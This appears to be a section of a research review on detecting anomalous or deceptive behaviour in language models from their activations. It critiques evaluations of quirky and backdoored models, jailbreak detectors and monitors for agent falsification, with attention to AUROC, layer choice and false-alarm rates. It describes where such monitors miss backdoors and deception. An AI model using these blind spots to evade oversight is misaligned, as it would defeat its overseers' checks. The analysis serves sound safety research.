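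A strong behaviour may also produce little separation if it reuses computations the model already performs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines GAPERON, a public family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. The paper warns that if backdoors planted during pre-training work through a model's usual computations, detectors that look for out-of-distribution activations can miss them. Bob's sentiment rule may be a mild case, since any model that judges reviews already responds to positive words, whereas raising the first digit of a sum by one is an unusual computation. Nobody has tested this explanation on the quirky models.

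These models may have learned to respond to a cue rather than to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to a user named Alice, which they think is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Bob's rules have the same form. Smith and colleagues add that conditioned responses and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so even a reliable link between quirkiness and detection might not hold for a model that deceives strategically.

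### Shifts unrelated to the anomaly

SciQ was an exception to the pattern for separation, with low AUROCs even where S was above 0.1. This may be because its correct answers were over 99% "true" in the trusted set and over 99% "false" in the test set.

On hard questions where the two rules disagree, Bob's answer is almost always "true", as it was for nearly every trusted example. If activations reflect the answer, Bob's prompts on these questions will resemble the trusted data more than Alice's do.

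Suppose the trusted activations are centred at 0 along one direction in activation space, Alice's hard questions at 5 and Bob's at 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The separation between Alice and Bob is 2, far above 0.1. But Bob's questions are closer to the trusted centre, so a detector that scores questions by their distance from that centre would have an AUROC of about 0.08.

The scores on Mistral fit this account, since LOF did much worse than chance on SciQ only where the rules disagree.

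The label shift is even more complete on Population, where LOF was almost perfect on Mistral but little better than chance on Llama. A label shift therefore doesn't always prevent detection. It probably hurts detection most when the activations reflect the type of name weakly and the answer strongly.

Reweighting the trusted examples would not solve the problem, because they include almost no "false" answers in SciQ and none in population. An overseer could still notice the problem without labels, because the model's answers would change from nearly all "true" to mostly "false".

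### Llama and Mistral

EleutherAI traces Llama's lower detection scores to lower separation in its hidden states, and suggests that this may be connected with how it answered. On the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama was less confident than Mistral, which was more often confident and wrong. Llama also had a lower loss on most datasets, so it was better at the tasks themselves. Longer training would probably not have made it more quirky, because EleutherAI had already trained it until the validation loss began to rise.

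These observations suggest that more capable models may be harder to monitor in this way. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more tokens may make detection harder, and note that this would reverse a trend from 2022, when Bai and colleagues found anomalies easier to detect with larger models. The two results need not conflict, because Bai and colleagues compared models of different sizes, while Llama and Mistral are nearly the same size. Bai and colleagues were also rejecting harmful or unusual requests, which are strange as inputs.

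Comparing one model of each kind cannot show which difference matters. Llama and Mistral come from different developers and differ in training data, vocabulary and amount of training, and they may have responded differently to fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues say the trend needs more experiments. Fine-tuning successive pre-training checkpoints of one model on the same datasets would be more informative, because the main difference between them would be the amount of training.

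The gap between Llama and Mistral depends on the task as well as the model. Llama's anomalies are not always hard to detect, since the Mahalanobis distance did very well on all five of Llama's arithmetic tasks and on the fixed-tag backdoor. When Mallen and colleagues compared eight models of up to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference, although the two fixed names may have made that version of the task too easy.

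EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging and gave further work on anomaly detection a lower priority. That was reasonable, since the method had failed on the first new model it was tried on, but this failure is weaker evidence about how detection changes with capability.

### Separation in the outputs

Internal differences were only weakly related to differences in outputs, so outputs may be a poor guide to whether an activation detector will work. EleutherAI calculated the same separation measure on the output logits and found an R² of only 0.09 between separation in the hidden states and in the logits. A similar comparison, with hidden-state separation averaged over layers, gave an R² of 0.18.

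The total variance of the logits did slightly better, with an R² of 0.21. An overseer can measure this variance without knowing which prompts are Bob's, so it might serve as a rough warning that detection will be difficult. The relationship is weak, though, so the warning would often be wrong.

The R² measures how closely two averages track each other across models, datasets and layers, whereas a detector has to rank individual prompts within one dataset. A low R² therefore doesn't show that outputs are a poor substitute for activations in detection. Output scores could separate Alice from Bob on every dataset even if the size of that separation were unrelated to the size of the internal separation.

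The measure also misses some differences in behaviour. If the margin between "Yes" and "No" is +4 on half the questions and −4 on the other half under both names, both averages are zero and so is the separation, even if the two names produce opposite answers to every question. This cancellation may explain part of the weak relationship.

The comparison also has fewer independent points than it appears to. Each layer has its own hidden-state separation, but all layers of a model share one set of logits for a given dataset. Dozens of points therefore repeat the same output value, and the effective sample size is closer to the number of model and dataset combinations, which is twenty or so.

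### Chosen layers and unequal averages

The same problem affects the claim that separation predicts detection. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a plot with hundreds of points contains far fewer independent tests. The quirky-model tables also give no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether gaps of a few hundredths are just noise.

Choosing a layer with test labels can raise a score considerably. On NLI with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.549 across single layers but scored 0.726 at the selected layer. Chance can produce part of such a gain. If 32 layers were all useless and their AUROCs had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would score about 0.56 on average.

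The column of best scores in Johnston and colleagues' tables also does not match its caption, which defines it as the highest AUROC from any layer or from the aggregate. For Llama's attribution features with the Mahalanobis distance on addition, the column gives 0.838, although the aggregate scored 0.918. The column lists layer 31 for this detector on every dataset, so it probably shows the layer with the best average.

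Two methods that perform almost equally well can appear to differ when their scores are averaged over different datasets. For offline detection on Mistral, the published means are 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the Gaussian mixture, but this gap probably comes from two easy tasks, multiplication and modular addition. The likelihood ratio scored 1.000 on both at layer 19, and the tables have no Gaussian mixture scores for either. On the seven datasets the two detectors share, their means at that layer are 0.805 and 0.803.

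Selection also affected the measurement-tampering results, though less directly. Roger and colleagues tuned their methods on measurement prediction, which needs no true labels, but used the true labels to decide which methods to present in the main paper. Methods chosen this way are likely to do somewhat worse on new data. Roger and colleagues explain the uneven gains by the evidence that failed tampering leaves, but this explanation rests on only four datasets.

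Neither the quirky datasets nor the measurement-tampering datasets put any pressure on a model to evade detection.

### Rare anomalies and low false-alarm rates

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal inputs. Only about 1.6% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right while still catching 80% of anomalies, it could flag no more than 0.08% of normal inputs.

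If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed Gaussian distributions with equal variance, this detector's AUROC would be 0.96. Raising its threshold until it flagged only 0.08% of normal inputs would reduce the share of anomalies it caught from 80% to about 25%. Real detectors with the same AUROC can do much worse at such a low false-positive rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no overseer would use.

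A detector's catch rate can depend heavily on how many false alarms its threshold allows, even when its AUROC is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a related detector, a probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, tracks how a prompt's activations rank among those of harmless and malicious reference prompts from layer to layer. For Llama 2, the table compares MTK with a linear probe and with windowed perplexity, which detects improbable stretches of text. Thresholds come from real users' prompts, and the detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of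 attack.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at a 5% threshold | Caught at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Perplexity looks barely useful by AUROC, and far worse than MTK, but at the stricter threshold it caught more attacks than MTK with fewer false alarms on the test prompts (0.6% against 1.4%). It caught every prompt from one attack that adds strange suffixes but missed most fluent attacks. Comparing methods only by AUROC can therefore mislead readers about whether activations beat a text-only baseline in practice. The linear probe kept its advantage at both thresholds.

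A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate. On the suffix attack, MTK caught 11.4% of attack prompts when it wrongly flagged 5.4% of normal ones, and 100% when it wrongly flagged 7.6%, because the attack's scores were bunched just below the first threshold.

Another risk is setting the threshold on the wrong data. When Tehabsim and colleagues used curated instructions to set a 5% threshold for MTK, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. There is a similar mismatch for quirky-model detectors, because their trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, so it is unclear how many of Alice's hard questions a threshold based on her easy ones would flag.

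Even with suitable data, an overseer needs many normal examples to be confident that the false-alarm rate is low. If the threshold is set at the highest score among *m* normal examples, the probability that the true false-alarm rate is above α is at most (1 − α)^*m*. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) uses this reasoning to show that 95% confidence in a rate of 5% requires at least 59 independent examples. The same formula gives 299 examples for a rate of 1%, and about 3,750 for the 0.08% in the example above. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a simpler rule, reporting detection at a 1% false-alarm rate only for test sets with at least 100 normal examples.

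False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks the same task repeatedly. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao therefore counts alarms per task. In a test of AI agents that might follow malicious instructions hidden in tool output, an activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs, but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold.

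Activations still had an advantage at low false-alarm rates in two of Gao's settings. A probe predicting whether a model would refuse a request detected 71.9% of refusals at a 5% threshold, compared with 61.3% for a baseline that used the text and another model's forecasts, and it raised fewer false alarms (1.8% against 4.7%). For high-stakes requests, an activation probe detected 50.0% and a baseline that used only the words detected 37.8%, though the probe raised slightly more false alarms. In the test with malicious instructions, the main activation monitor and the text-based baseline each detected two of the 38 cases.
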